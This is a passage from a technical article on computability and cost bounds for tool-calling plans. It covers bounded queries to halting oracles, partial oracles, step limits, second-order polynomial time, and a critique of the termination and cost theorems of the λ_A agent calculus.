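|        |-- yes: at least 7?    yes: 7 halt     no: 6 halt
|        `-- no:  at least 5?    yes: 5 halt     no: 4 halt
`-- no:  at least 2?
         |-- yes: at least 3?    yes: 3 halt     no: 2 halt
         `-- no:  at least 1?    yes: 1 halts    no: none halt
```

The count has eight possible values, from 0 to 7, and three yes/no answers distinguish exactly eight cases.

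Suppose the answers are yes, no and no, so exactly four programs halt. To find out which four, we can run all seven side by side until four have stopped. This is certain to happen, and once it does, we know that the other three will never halt.

This last stage needs an open-ended loop, because nobody knows beforehand how many steps the slowest of the four will take. A loop-free plan can leave the loop to `run` by passing it the list and a program that loops until four of the seven have stopped. The plan makes four calls, three to `halts` and one to `run`. This is fewer than calling `halts` on each of the seven programs, but it may not save time, because the call to `run` may take far longer than those seven calls would have.

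### Where the saving stops

A plan with three calls can't determine which of eight programs halt, even if we replace `halts` with any other yes/no oracle. In general, n calls aren't enough to determine which of 2^n programs halt. Gasarch gives a short proof of the smallest case, two programs and one call, in *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory*.

Suppose a procedure could always tell which of two programs x and y halt, using one yes/no question. We run it twice without consulting the oracle, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Each run may produce a verdict on the pair, such as "x halts and y doesn't", or may go on forever. At least one run produces the correct verdict. Now there are two cases:

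- For every x, there is some y for which both runs produce verdicts that agree about x. Then we can decide whether x halts by searching for such a y and accepting what the two verdicts agree on.
- For some program, call it x₀, there is no such y. Then two verdicts on x₀ and y never agree about x₀. Whether x₀ halts is a single fact, so some program contains it as a constant, even if we don't know which program that is. To decide whether y halts, this program waits for the verdict that is right about x₀. That verdict must be the correct one, so it is right about y as well.

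In both cases an ordinary program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The saving also depends on asking the questions one after another. Gasarch shows that ten successive questions to `halts` can settle 1,000 halting questions, but even 999 simultaneous ones can't. A plan could ask its questions all at once if the tool organised the same information differently. For example, the number of programs that halt, out of seven, can be written in three binary digits, and a plan could request all three together from a tool that reports any chosen digit. Such a tool is no more powerful than `halts` in the sense of Turing reducibility, since each can be computed from the other.

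For problems with a yes/no result, simultaneous questions do better. Buhrman and van Dam (1999), in *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity*, cite a result for oracles in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. With such an oracle, a polynomial-time program can decide exactly the same problems with k successive questions as with 2^k − 1 simultaneous ones. A plan of this kind could therefore replace three successive calls with seven simultaneous ones, which would be quicker if the calls are slow and can run in parallel.

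False answers are a more serious problem for the seven-program method. If only three programs halt but a false answer leads the plan to count four, the final call waits forever for a fourth. Gasarch shows that if a procedure must end whatever the oracle answers, n programs need n questions, so nothing is saved. Suppose n − 1 questions were enough. Since the procedure always ends, we could run it on every pattern of answers and list every verdict it might return about which programs halt. The list would have at most 2^(n−1) verdicts, but n programs can halt or not in 2^n ways, so at least one verdict is missing. We could then write n programs that each compute this list for the n programs themselves, choose the same missing verdict, and halt or loop as it specifies. (The recursion theorem lets programs refer to their own texts.) The procedure would be wrong about these programs on every pattern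 of answers.

With many other oracles, a plan needs as many calls as it has questions, even when false answers are not a concern. Beigel and colleagues call a set *verbose* if n questions to it are enough to answer 2^n − 1 questions about it, as with the halting problem, and *superterse* if answering n questions about it takes n questions to any oracle. Every undecidable set is truth-table equivalent to a superterse set and to a verbose one. Two tools can therefore be equally powerful by that standard and still differ greatly in how many calls a plan needs.

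These results also extend the file example to oracles that never change. The proof about the file compared two files. It would fail for one fixed file, because a plan could contain the total as a constant. Suppose instead that A is a fixed set that no program can decide. With n calls to `in_A`, a plan can settle n questions about A but not 2^n, so there is a shortest length of list that n calls can't settle. One more call is enough for lists of that length, because n calls can settle every question but the last and the extra call answers that one. An extra call therefore always makes some new function computable. It also follows that no loop-free plan with `in_A` and the plain interpreter can answer lists of every length, while a plan with `run_with_tools` can.

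If the plan only has to return "yes" or "no", extra calls sometimes add nothing. Gasarch describes an oracle that can answer questions about its combined answers to other questions, including whether those answers would make a given procedure return "yes". One call to this oracle can therefore replace any fixed number of simultaneous calls.

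## Does a plan that always ends still end when it calls tools?

A loop-free or bounded-loop plan ends if and only if every call it makes returns. If a call never returns, no later step can end the plan.

### The guarantee and its condition

The first claim follows by induction on the plan's text. It is easier to prove the slightly stronger claim that any stretch of plan text ends, whatever values its variables hold at the start, as long as every call it makes returns. The induction has one case for each way of building a plan.

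- Storing a value or returning a result is a single action.
- A call ends because we have assumed that it returns.
- If one stretch follows another, the first ends and leaves the variables with some values. The second ends from any starting values, including those.
- A branch compares two strings and then runs one of two shorter stretches, each of which ends.
- A loop reads its count once and gets some number n. The text inside the braces ends from any starting values, so n rounds of it end. An inner loop may have a different count in each round, but each count exists before its loop starts.

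An ordinary while-loop would break the last case, because every round might end without there ever being a last round.

The proof assumes nothing about the tools' answers and requires only that each call a run makes returns. If the server behind `status` is down, the order plan still finishes for customers who have no order, because it never calls `status` for them.

### One unanswered call

Kihara and Ng (2024), in *The subTuring degrees*, give an exact definition of computing with a tool that may not answer, which they adapt from earlier work by Sasso. The tool is a partial function g. The caller is a partial computable function Φ, which works out the next move from the input n and the answers so far:

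1. Compute Φ(n, a₀, ..., aₛ₋₁), where a₀, ..., aₛ₋₁ are the answers so far. If this never finishes, the whole computation never halts.
2. Otherwise, the result is a pair (i, q). If i = 1, the computation halts with output q.
3. If i = 0, then q is a query. If g(q) has a value, that value becomes the next answer aₛ, and the next round begins. If g(q) has no value, the computation never halts.

For the order plan, Φ("Ada") is the query `find_order("Ada")`, Φ("Ada", "A17") is the query `status("A17")`, and Φ("Ada", "A17", "lost") is the output "refund". Only the third step can fail. The first can't, because the plan's own logic between calls always finishes.

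*An order-reversing embedding of Turing degrees into Arthur–Nimue–Merlin degrees* (Abou Samra and Madore, 2026) describes a query to a partial oracle as a request for the value at n, as with a total oracle, plus a promise that the value exists. The plan "return run(p, x)" therefore relies on a promise that p halts on x, and in general nobody can check that promise beforehand.

Kihara and Ng note that their definition is monotone, meaning that if we extend g to more queries without changing its existing values, every result that Φ had with the old g stays the same. So if a dead server comes back, and the calls that already worked still return the same answers, a plan can gain new results but the ones it had can't change.

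The definition also allows only one call at a time, which limits what a plan can compute. Suppose two servers hold copies of a record and at least one of them is running, but the plan can't tell which. The plan may get stuck if the first server it calls is down, whereas a program that could call both at once would always get the record. Kleene's older notion of computing from a partial function allows such parallel calls, and Kihara and Ng point out that it gives a different theory. For total functions, Kihara and Ng's notion agrees with ordinary Turing reducibility.

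A plan can get around the restriction if the things that may hang are programs. Abou Samra and Madore open with a riddle in which King Arthur puts yes/no questions to Merlin, who replies to each with a Turing machine that halts exactly if the answer is yes. Arthur can learn the answer by asking his question and then its negation, and running the two machines side by side until one halts, as exactly one will. A plan can do the same with a single call to `run`, as in the method for seven programs, and the parallel work then happens inside the tool. This doesn't help with the two servers, because `run` can't execute a server whose program it doesn't have.

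### Step limits

An obvious repair to try is an interpreter that always answers. It would return the correct result for every program that halts and an arbitrary value for every program that doesn't, since those have no correct result. Abou Samra and Madore describe an oracle of this kind for programs that output true or false. It returns the program's output if the program halts, and may return either value otherwise.

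The diagonal argument rules out a program that does this job. If `guess` were such a program, a program d could call it on d's own text and return the opposite value, so d would halt with an output that `guess` got wrong. The argument still works if `guess` may reply "don't know", because d can return true in that case, and `guess` has then failed on a program that halts. Any interpreter that always answers must therefore give a wrong answer or reply "don't know" for some halting programs.

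A *step limit* forces the tool to stop. `run(p, x, t)` runs program p on input x for at most t steps. If p halts in time, the tool returns "done:" followed by the result, and otherwise it returns "timeout". (Without the prefix, a real timeout would look the same as a program that outputs "timeout".) Since t is finite, the tool is total, and a plan that calls no other tools always ends.

The limit rules out every result that takes more than t steps, and how much that matters depends on how t is set. Suppose the plan's text sets t to 1,000, and the interpreter counts the steps of a Turing machine that starts at the first digit of its input. One such call never reaches the last digit of a 2,000-digit number, so it can't determine whether the number is even.

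A limit that grows with the input is much better. The call `run(p, x, x)` allows up to 999 steps for a three-digit number and up to 999,999 for a six-digit one. An earlier call can also compute the limit for a later one. In x steps, a program can write a number with roughly x digits, so the next call can have a limit of about 10ˣ steps. Each further call can add one more level to this tower of exponentials. No physical computer could get near the second limit, let alone the third, so this is enough for practical purposes. But the text of a loop-free plan fixes the tower's height, and some computable functions eventually need more steps than a tower of any fixed height.

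If bounded-loop plans have a tool that adds one to a number, the step-limited interpreter doesn't let them compute any new functions, because it is primitive recursive and they can already compute every primitive recursive function.

Every computable rule for choosing t from p and x cuts off some program that would have finished. Otherwise, we could decide the halting problem by computing t and running p on x for t steps.

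A timeout message shows that p doesn't halt on x within t steps. But p may still halt later, so for any value of t, a plan that treats "timeout" as "never halts" is wrong about some programs.

Raising the limit can turn a timeout into a result, and it never changes a result that the tool has already produced. The same isn't true of the plan around it:

```
y := call run(p, x, t)
if y = "timeout" then { return "keep the file" }
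else { return "delete the file" }
```

If p needs 5,000 steps, raising t from 1,000 to 10,000 reverses the plan's result. This couldn't happen with the interpreter that hangs, because a plan that hangs has no result to reverse. A step limit therefore guarantees termination but gives up monotonicity, and whoever writes the plan has to decide how to handle a timeout, since p might finish under a larger limit.

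Real systems more often limit running time than the number of steps. The outcome then depends on how busy the machine is, so the same call may time out on one run and succeed on another. If the tool acts on the world, a timeout also leaves its effect uncertain. For example, when a call to `cancel_order` times out, the order may or may not have been cancelled.

### Describing a recursion without running it

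The limit doesn't have to be part of the tool. It can belong to the program that executes the plan, and a construction from 2015 shows how much depends on that program. McBride, in *Turing-Completeness Totally Free*, works in Agda, a programming language whose compiler accepts a function only if it can verify that the function always returns. Here is one that Agda rejects:

```
fusc(0)     = 0
fusc(n + 1) = fusc(fusc(n)) + 1
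```

The function just returns its input, but the outer call takes the result of the inner call as its argument, and Agda's check can't see that this argument is getting smaller. McBride's first move is to replace each recursive call with a request that somebody else will answer:

```
fusc(0):       return 0
fusc(n + 1):   request n   --> a
               request a   --> b
               return b + 1
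```

Agda accepts this version, which makes at most two requests and then returns. It is a loop-free plan whose one tool is the function that the plan defines. For each input, the definition gives a request-response tree, with a branch for every possible answer.

The second move, *expansion*, replaces every request in a tree with the whole tree for that request. For example, the tree for fusc(2) has a request for 1, followed by a request for whatever value comes back. After one round of expansion, every request that remains on the path of correct answers is for 0. The tree for 0 has no requests, so a second round removes these requests and leaves the value 2.

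What remains is to choose a *driver*, the program that does the expanding. McBride gives several.

The simplest engine receives a number of units of "petrol" in advance and expands the tree that many times. It then returns the value if no requests are left, and a failure otherwise. It always ends, and more petrol can only turn failures into values. McBride describes the engine as using one unit for each recursive call, but in the code it uses one unit for each round, which expands all open requests together. So petrol limits how deeply calls nest, not how many there are. For example, fusc(10) needs 10 units and makes 2,046 recursive calls.

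Another driver has no limit. It turns the tree into a process that either has a value now or will continue later, an idea that McBride takes from Venanzio Capretta. Each recursive call adds one "later". The process may go on forever, but Agda accepts it because each step ends. Whoever runs the process can decide after each step whether to go on, which McBride describes as a promise to obey control-C, the keys that interrupt a running program. Running the petrol engine with 0 units, then 1, then 2, until a value appears also gives an unlimited search, the same kind that Kleene's normal form theorem isolates.

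The last driver requires a proof that every chain of requests ends for a given input. With that proof, it returns the value and needs no failure message.

In Agda, such trees can describe every computation that a Turing machine can carry out. The tree for a machine's state returns that state if it is a halting state, and otherwise requests the outcome for the next state.

Idris, another language with a termination checker, has a working version of the construction in its module *Data.Recursion.Free*. The two kinds of node are called "Tell" and "Ask", and the comments refer to whatever answers an "Ask" as an oracle. A directive in the module makes the compiler check that everything in it is total. The petrol engine passes this check without help, but in the unlimited driver the programmer has to use a marker to vouch for the one step that the compiler doesn't verify.

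### Is a language without loops Turing-complete?

McBride concludes that people shouldn't say whether a language is Turing-complete without making clear how its programs run. On this view, people can do the same things with partial and total languages, but the languages differ in what they can guarantee.

Suppose the plan language has a tool called `again`, and the driver answers each call to it by running the same plan on the new arguments. If there are no other tools, every value is one of the plan's constants or original inputs, so `again` can receive only finitely many different arguments. If a call leads to another call with the same arguments before it has returned, it will never return. A checker can detect this, so it can always decide whether the plan ends. The language therefore isn't Turing-complete, even with an unlimited driver.

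If the plans can also call a tool that adds one, the unlimited driver lets them compute every Turing-computable function, by Moschovakis's result on recursive definitions. If the driver instead answers every call to `again` with a failure message, the same plans can do very little. So McBride is right that the label depends on the driver, but the driver supplies only repetition. The language and its tools must still provide a way to build new data.

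The construction also does not give a language of terminating programs its own interpreter. The petrol engine avoids the diagonal argument because it sometimes returns a failure, and the unlimited driver avoids it because it returns a process that may never produce a value.

For someone choosing a plan language, "not Turing-complete" is therefore a limited assurance, because it covers only what plans do between tool calls. Whether a plan ends also depends on what answers its calls, and a tool that starts new plans can act as McBride's unlimited driver.

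### When every run ends but no time limit exists

Suppose that every tool is total, so the plan ends whatever the answers are. It is tempting to infer that some time limit covers all its runs. This plan is a counterexample:

```
n := call read_number()
repeat n times { y := call ping() }
return "done"
```

It ends for every answer. But for any proposed limit, `read_number` might return a larger number, so no limit holds for all answers.

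Kajikawa, Kaku and colleagues (2026), in *Modified realizability subtoposes and total Weihrauch reducibility*, study computations of this general kind. A computation must end on every answer the oracle could conceivably give, but it only has to produce the right result on the correct answers. Its request-response tree is then *well-founded*, meaning that it has no infinite path. The tree of the plan above is well-founded. It has a path of one call, for when n is 0, and paths of every length from two calls up.

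The plan has no limit on how long it can run because `read_number` has infinitely many possible answers. If it could return only finitely many numbers, there would be a largest one, and the plan would have a limit. This follows more generally from *König's lemma*, which says that if each node of a tree has finitely many branches and every path is finite, then the whole tree is finite. For example, in an infinite tree with two branches at each node, at least one of the root's branches must lead to infinitely many nodes. The same is true at the next node along that branch, so repeatedly choosing such a branch traces an infinite path, which corresponds to a run that never ends.

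*Relativization of the Theory of Computational Complexity* (Lynch, Meyer and Fischer, 1976) uses this to compute limits on running time. If a program ends for every oracle that answers yes or no, it can be simulated on a fixed input without an oracle by following both answers at every query. The resulting tree of runs is finite by König's lemma, so the simulation finishes, and the length of the longest run is a limit that holds for every oracle. This is called a *compactness argument* because it replaces infinitely many oracles with finitely many patterns of answers. The paper's time measure counts each query as one step, so the limit covers the caller's work but not the oracle's.

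The same argument proves Nerode's theorem that truth-table reductions are exactly the Turing reductions that end whatever the oracle answers, which Cenzer and Remmel also credit to Boris Trakhtenbrot. A truth-table reduction always ends because it asks a prepared list of questions and looks up the result in a table. Conversely, if a procedure ends on every pattern of answers, we can build a truth table for any input. For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we run the procedure on all 2ⁿ patterns of answers about the numbers below n, and stop at the first n for which it always ends without asking about any other number. König's lemma guarantees that there is such an n, and the 2ⁿ results are the truth table.

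Ending with the actual oracle isn't enough for this. An exercise in Cenzer and Remmel suggests an example. Let A be the set of procedures that end on every input and every pattern of answers, and let B be the set of procedures in A that return "no" when run on their own text with A as the oracle. To decide whether a procedure e is in B, we first ask the oracle whether e is in A. If it isn't, the answer is no. If it is, we run e on its own text, which always ends, and check whether it returns "no". This method always works if the oracle's answers are true, but a false "yes" to the first question may start a run that never ends. Every other method of deciding B from A also runs forever on some false answers. If a procedure decided B from A and ended on all answers, it would itself be in A. On its own text it would then return "no" exactly when the right answer was "yes", so it would be wrong.

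Kajikawa and colleagues prove that the oracle that gives arbitrary values for non-halting programs doesn't let plans compute new functions, as long as the result must be the same whichever arbitrary values the plan receives. This holds even though no program can replace the oracle, and even if the plan can also call a tool for open-ended search. An ordinary program can find the result by following both answers to every question while it runs the programs in question in the background. Whenever one of them halts, the ordinary program discards the branch with the wrong answer. Here too, the branches that are never discarded form a finite tree, so eventually only they are left, and all of them have ended with the same result.

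### What a cap on answer length achieves

The compactness argument works only if each call has finitely many possible answers and a program can list them. Yes/no answers are the simplest case, but capping the length of answers is also enough. The cap can differ from call to call if a program can compute it from the earlier answers.

Even when a limit exists, it may be too large to be useful. If `read_number` can return at most three digits, the plan above makes at most 999 rounds. If it can return twenty digits, the limit is just under 10²⁰ rounds, which would take about three million years at a million rounds per second. Generating the tree to find the limit is also impractical, since a single answer of twenty printable characters has more than 10³⁹ possible values. For designers, a cap on the loop count is therefore far more useful than a cap on the length of the answer that sets it.

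Without any cap, there is still a weaker guarantee that each run depends on only finitely many of the oracle's answers. *Internal Effectful Forcing in System T* (Escardó, da Rocha Paiva and colleagues, 2025) studies System T, a small language in which every program ends. It gives each program that consults an oracle a *dialogue tree*, another name for a request-response tree, and the guarantee holds because every path in this tree is finite. If the set of possible answers is finite, searching the whole tree for the largest query gives a single bound for all oracles. If answers can be arbitrary numbers, each oracle still has a bound, but the bound may differ between oracles. Escardó and colleagues also show that System T can express these trees itself, and they checked the proofs in Agda.

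Lynch and colleagues describe the same limit. They say their definitions could allow oracles that return numbers, but some of their proofs would then fail, including the one that depends on the compactness argument.

The text of a loop-free plan limits the depth of the tree even if a call has infinitely many possible answers, as in the order plan, so König's lemma isn't needed. This limit is on calls and steps, with each comparison counting as one step however long the strings are. But comparing two long strings can take time proportional to their length, so even a loop-free plan has no limit in seconds unless something caps both the length of the answers and the time each tool may take.

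## Can the cost of a plan be bounded before it runs?

The text of a loop-free plan limits how many calls it can make, so one upper bound on its cost is the maximum number of calls times the price of the most expensive call. The order plan makes at most two calls, so if each call costs at most a cent, no run costs more than two cents, whatever the tools return.

This works when calls have a flat price. Many tools charge for the amount of text they read and write, and then nobody can look up the price of the most expensive call, because it depends on the length of the question, which may be another tool's answer. In the order plan, `status` receives whatever `find_order` returns. If that is an order number, the `status` call is cheap, but if it is the customer's entire correspondence, the call may cost thousands of times as much. So a limit on cost also needs a limit on the length of the text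 that tools read and write.

### Following the sizes from call to call

Suppose we know two functions for each tool. Let g(n) be the length of its longest answer to any question of at most n characters, and c(n) the highest price of such a call. If the plan uses several tools, take the largest value at each n. To keep the formulas short, suppose that every call has one argument. Let M₀ be the length of the plan's longest input or constant, and define

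Mᵢ = max(Mᵢ₋₁, g(Mᵢ₋₁))

A plan can copy strings but can't lengthen them, so after i calls it holds nothing longer than Mᵢ. Its next question is therefore no longer than Mᵢ either, and m calls cost at most

c(M₀) + c(M₁) + ... + c(Mₘ₋₁)

(If calls have up to k arguments, replace M by kM inside c and g.)

Suppose a tool `double` returns its input concatenated with itself, and a plan consists of the line `x := call double(x)` written out 20 times, followed by `return x`. If `x` starts at 1 KiB, it reaches 1 MiB after ten calls and 1 GiB after twenty.

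Suppose `double` charges one cent for each MiB it reads. The first call costs about a thousandth of a cent, but twenty calls read 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2¹⁹ = 1,048,575 KiB and cost about $10.24. That is more than 50,000 times the estimate from multiplying the first call's cost by 20. Multiplying the number of calls by the cost of the most expensive one still gives a valid upper bound. The last call reads 512 MiB and costs $5.12, so the bound is about $102. But finding the cost of the last call requires tracking the sizes through the nineteen calls before it.

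Few tools exactly double their input, but one that returns a document along with comments on it comes close. Even if each call lengthens a text by only 20 percent, the text is about 38 times as long after twenty calls.

A bound on cost alone therefore can't be carried from one call to the next. In *A Characterization of Basic Feasible Functionals Through Higher-Order Rewriting and Tuple Interpretations*, Baillot, Dal Lago and colleagues (2024) study programs written as rewriting rules. They give each function two bounds, one on its cost and one on the size of its result. If these bounds grow only polynomially and the rules meet a few other conditions, the program computes something feasible in a standard sense explained below. Every computation that is feasible in that sense also has such a program. They say that the older method, which gives each function a single number, couldn't have produced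 this result.

They also had to deal with what they call the size-explosion problem, in which a program copies data and then works through the copies, so that a few steps can involve an enormous amount of data. They address this by limiting how much a data structure's counted size can exceed that of its parts, and by letting several places in a structure share one copy.

### Capping the answers

Suppose the program that runs the plan cuts off every answer after L characters. Then no string in the plan is ever longer than M = max(M₀, L), so m calls cost at most m · c(M), which is again linear in m.

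With a cap of 4 KiB, the first call in the doubling plan reads 1 KiB, the second reads 2 KiB, and each later call reads 4 KiB, so twenty calls read 75 KiB and forty read 155 KiB. Without the cap, forty calls would read almost 1 PiB, about a million times as much as twenty would.

A cap on answer length can make a plan fail or compute the wrong result. If the runner cuts an answer off partway through a number, the plan gets a different number, and a later step may use it without detecting the error. The runner can more safely return a failure message instead of an overlong answer, but the plan must then handle that message, as it must handle a timeout. Some plans also need long answers, so the plan that added up the numbers in a file with one call to `read_file` stops working once the file is longer than the cap.

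The cap also limits only M, not the function c, because a tool's hidden work can cost far more than the length of its answer suggests. Someone still has to guarantee a maximum cost for questions of a given length, or make the tool stop when it reaches a set limit.

### What a cheap oracle can save

Complexity theorists have studied cost relative to an oracle since the 1970s. Lynch and colleagues allow any measure of cost that satisfies two axioms: a computation has a finite cost if and only if it ends, and a program with access to the same oracle can check whether a given computation has a given cost. The number of steps satisfies both axioms, and so does the number of tape squares used, if a computation that never ends counts as using infinitely many.

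One of their theorems concerns what happens when a program has to do its oracle's work itself. Suppose a program computes f with an oracle for the set B at a cost of at most t(x) on input x, and another program decides whether y is in B at a cost of at most t′(y). Then some program computes f without an oracle, and for all but finitely many x it costs at most

g₁(x, t(x), largest t′(y) for y up to g₂(x, t(x)))

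Here g₁ and g₂ are computable functions that depend only on how we measure cost. The inner part, g₂(x, t(x)), limits which numbers the program can query, because a program with a small budget can't write down a large query. The "largest t′(y)" is the highest cost of any single call it could make.

The formula is simpler for tape squares. A program that uses s squares can only query numbers below 2ˢ, so the combined program needs roughly the larger of s and the most space that deciding membership in B takes for any such number. Each call can reuse the squares of the one before, whereas steps and money add up across calls.

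It follows that an oracle that is easy to compute can't save much work. But these theorems cover only yes/no oracles, whose answers can't make the next question longer, so the doubling problem never arises. Lynch and colleagues also prove that for any computable limit on running time, some computable function exceeds it on almost all inputs, whichever yes/no oracle a program has, because writing down the function's values alone takes too long. A tool that returns strings, however, can deliver such a value in one call.

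### A bound that takes the tool as an argument

If a plan calls tools that return strings, the bound must depend on how fast their answers grow. Robert Constable asked in 1973 what polynomial time should mean for such programs. Kurt Mehlhorn gave a full definition in 1976, and Bruce Kapron and Stephen Cook gave an equivalent one based on machines in 1996. Kapron and Steinberg (2018), in *Type-two polynomial-time and restricted lookahead*, explain the machine-based definition and look for simpler ones.

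The *size function* |φ|(n) of a tool φ is the length of its longest answer to any question of at most n characters, which is g(n) above. A *second-order polynomial* P(l, n) is an expression built from 0, 1, a number n and a function l by repeatedly adding, multiplying and applying l. A program runs in polynomial time if there is a single such P for which it takes at most P(|φ|, n) steps with every tool φ and every input of length n.

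For the order plan, n is the length of the customer's name, l(n) limits the order number, and l(l(n)) limits the word that `status` returns. The expression n + l(n) + l(l(n)) therefore limits the total length of the strings involved. Its value depends heavily on l:

| Longest answer to a question of length n | n + l(n) + l(l(n)) |
|---|---|
| 100 characters | n + 200 |
| 2n characters | 7n |
| n² characters | n + n² + n⁴ |

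Working out the expression requires knowing only the plan, and someone who knows the tools can then supply l. *Complete and tractable machine-independent characterizations of second-order polytime* (2022) reports a consensus that the class of *basic feasible functionals* is the natural extension of polynomial time to programs that take functions as inputs. Baillot and colleagues' pairs of bounds describe the same class.

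Kapron and Steinberg count a call as one step, so that a program's measured speed doesn't depend on the quality of its libraries or on slow users. To get a plan's total cost, we still have to add the cost of each call.

Every loop-free plan has a bound of this kind, because l never needs to be nested more deeply than the number of calls in the plan's text. This includes the doubling plan, whose bound nests l twenty times. For l(n) = 2n, that bound is about a million times n, which is linear in n. The plan counts as feasible in the theory because the number 20 doesn't depend on the input, but a factor of a million may be too large in practice.

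A loop fails the test if it calls a tool on the tool's previous answer once for every character of the input. The bound would have to nest l as many times as the input has characters, but any single expression nests it a fixed number of times. With `double` as the tool, the result grows exponentially. This loop still passes an older and weaker test of Cook's, *oracle polynomial time*, which compares the number of steps with the length of the longest string among the input and the answers. It passes because it takes few steps relative to the length of its final string, which can reach a gigabyte. Limiting a plan's steps relative to the size of its data therefore gives little protection if the plan can make the data grow.

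The simple bound from the start of this section also has a corrected form here. Suppose the tool is itself a program that calls some further tool φ and takes at most P(|φ|, n) steps, while the plan takes at most Q(l, n) steps with a tool whose size function is l. No program can write an answer longer than its own running time, so we can use P(|φ|, ·) as the plan's l. Let N be the resulting limit on the plan's steps:

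N = Q(P(|φ|, ·), n)

The plan makes at most N calls, and no query is longer than N. The whole system therefore takes at most N · P(|φ|, N) steps, up to a constant factor. This bound is again the number of calls times the most steps any call can take, but here N already accounts for how long the answers may be.

### Counting how often questions get longer

Second-order polynomials are awkward to work with, so Kapron and Steinberg looked for a condition that uses only ordinary ones. They count how many times in a run a program asks a question longer than all its earlier questions, with the first question included. Suppose this never happens more than r times, and the program passes Cook's weaker test with a polynomial p. Then its running time has a second-order polynomial bound in which l is nested r times:

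p(l(p(l(... p(n) ...)))) + p(n)

This follows from tracing the program from one record question to the next. The program can take at most p(n) steps before its first call, so the first question has at most p(n) characters and its answer at most l(p(n)). The program can then take at most p(l(p(n))) steps before it has to end or ask a longer question, and so on.

The bound grows with the number of record questions, and a plan can make very many calls with only one record question among them. Kapron and Steinberg describe a program that queries a tool about every initial segment of a string and reports the length of the longest answer. Every question is a record if the program starts with the shortest segment and works up, but only the first is if it starts with the whole string. The doubling plan can't reorder its questions, because each one is the answer to the one before.

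Counting record answers instead of record questions gives a stricter condition. A program given p and a limit r on the number of record answers can display an estimate of its remaining time that needs at most r revisions.

Kapron and Steinberg define a loop that feeds a tool its own last answer and cuts every answer to a length set in advance. The loop needs only one record question if its first question is long enough. With ordinary polynomial-time functions and the freedom to combine programs, it can express every basic feasible functional. So designers can require every loop to cap its answers this way without losing anything the theory considers feasible.

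In *A tier-based typed programming language characterizing Feasible Functionals*, Hainry, Kapron and colleagues (2021) limit the length of questions to the oracle and let its answers be any length. Some earlier languages required a limit on the size of every answer inside a loop. Hainry and colleagues consider this impractical because nobody can predict how long an oracle's answers will be. (A runner that cuts answers off doesn't have to predict their length, but it may damage them.) In their language, every call includes a second string, and the runtime cuts the question to about the length of that string.

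This alone wouldn't be enough, since the second string could itself be a long answer. A type checker therefore sorts the variables into numbered tiers and restricts how values in one tier may influence another, much as some security checkers stop secrets from leaking into public output. Programs that pass can have only a fixed number of record questions. The check takes time cubic in the length of the program, and it rejects some programs that are fast. It guarantees the bound only for programs that end, and no checker can determine whether every program ends. In a bounded-loop language with total tools, every program would end.

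A bound in terms of |φ| is also hard to use when only the tool is available. Finding |φ|(n) seems to require trying every question of up to n characters, and Kapron and Cook proved that no polynomial-time program can compute it from the tool. *Polynomial running times for polynomial-time oracle machines* (2017) describes the related problem that second-order polynomials aren't *time-constructible*, so a program can't in general use one as a clock and stop when the time is up. Limits in terms of the longest answer so far are easier to enforce, because the runner can check them after every step. For a plan, l should therefore come from a cap that the runner enforces or from a promise by the tool's provider.

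### Short plans that run for longer than anyone can wait

So far the number of calls has been small or known. With bounded loops, it may be neither. In the following plan, the only tool is `add`, which adds two numbers, and the plan uses it only to add one:

```
x := "1"
repeat n times {
  y := "1"
  repeat x times {
    repeat y times { y := call add(y, "1") }
  }
  x := y
}
return x
```

Since the innermost loop can't change its own count, it doubles y. The middle loop does this x times, so y becomes 2ˣ, and the outer loop then sets x to this value. After one, two, three and four rounds of the outer loop, x is 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. For n = 4, the plan makes 65,554 calls. For n = 5, it makes more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits. Every answer is at most one digit longer than the question, and the plan always ends.

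How fast the numbers in a plan can grow depends on how deeply its loops are nested. If no loop contains another, and the only tool adds one, the numbers grow at most in proportion to the plan's inputs. A loop inside a loop can produce exponentials, and a third level can produce towers of exponentials.

In *Primitive Recursive Functions For A Working Programmer*, matklad concludes that banning unbounded loops does not prevent slow programs, because any program that needs fewer than 2^(2^N) steps on inputs of size N has an equivalent that uses only bounded loops. In practice, a program that ends after a billion years is as bad as one that never ends. matklad knows of two approaches that work. A language can ensure that processing time is obviously proportional to input size, or the runner can count steps and stop the program when it reaches a limit.

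For plans, a limit on loop counts lies between these two. If the runner refuses any count above 100, a call inside three nested loops runs at most a million times. A checker can then compute a limit on the number of calls from the plan's text and, if the answers are also capped, multiply it by c(M).

### Testing a cost theorem for agents

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves bounds of this kind for AI agents. λ_A, published in April 2026, extends the *typed lambda calculus*, a minimal language in which programs are functions and a checker makes sure that each function receives the right kind of input. It adds model calls, tool calls, memory and a loop with a limit, written fixₙ. A compiler turns ordinary configuration files for agents into this language, so that the setting "maxSteps: 20" becomes fix₂₀. (Liu also uses the calculus to look for mistakes in real configurations.)

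The body of the loop is a function that receives the current input and a second function, `self`. Calling `self` runs the loop again with the limit reduced by one. When the limit reaches zero, the loop returns its input unchanged. In a typical agent, the body calls a model to select a tool, runs the tool, adds the result to the agent's notes and calls `self`, until the model's output ends the loop.

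Liu states two theorems. The termination theorem says that fixₙ ends after at most n *unfoldings*, or executions of the body, provided that every model and tool call ends. The cost theorem says that the total cost is at most

n × (price of the dearest call)

With a limit of 20 and a price of one cent per call, this comes to 20 cents.

Both theorems assume that tools always return. Liu states this assumption explicitly, including in the proofs written for the proof checker Coq, and notes that real services may violate it because of timeouts and rate limits. If a tool charges by the minute and a call hangs, the cost has no limit.

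To test the cost theorem, Liu compared predicted and actual numbers of calls for five programs:

| Program | Limit n | Predicted maximum | Actual calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Factorial of 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Research agent | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Self-learning agent | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Refinement loop | 5 | 10 | 3 |

No program exceeded its prediction. But the prediction for the three agents is 2n calls, one to the model and one to a tool in each round, whereas the theorem's bound is n. The proof has the same discrepancy, since its limit of one call per unfolding conflicts with its description of the body, which calls the model and then selects a tool. An agent that uses a tool in all 20 rounds makes 40 calls and costs 40 cents, which is the maximum Liu gives beside the table but twice the theorem's bound. The experiment couldn't have exposed the mistake, because none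 of the five programs made more than n calls.

The termination theorem has a larger gap. Its proof says that the body can call `self` at most once per unfolding. Consider this body, written here in ordinary notation:

```
body(self, x) = self(self(x))
```

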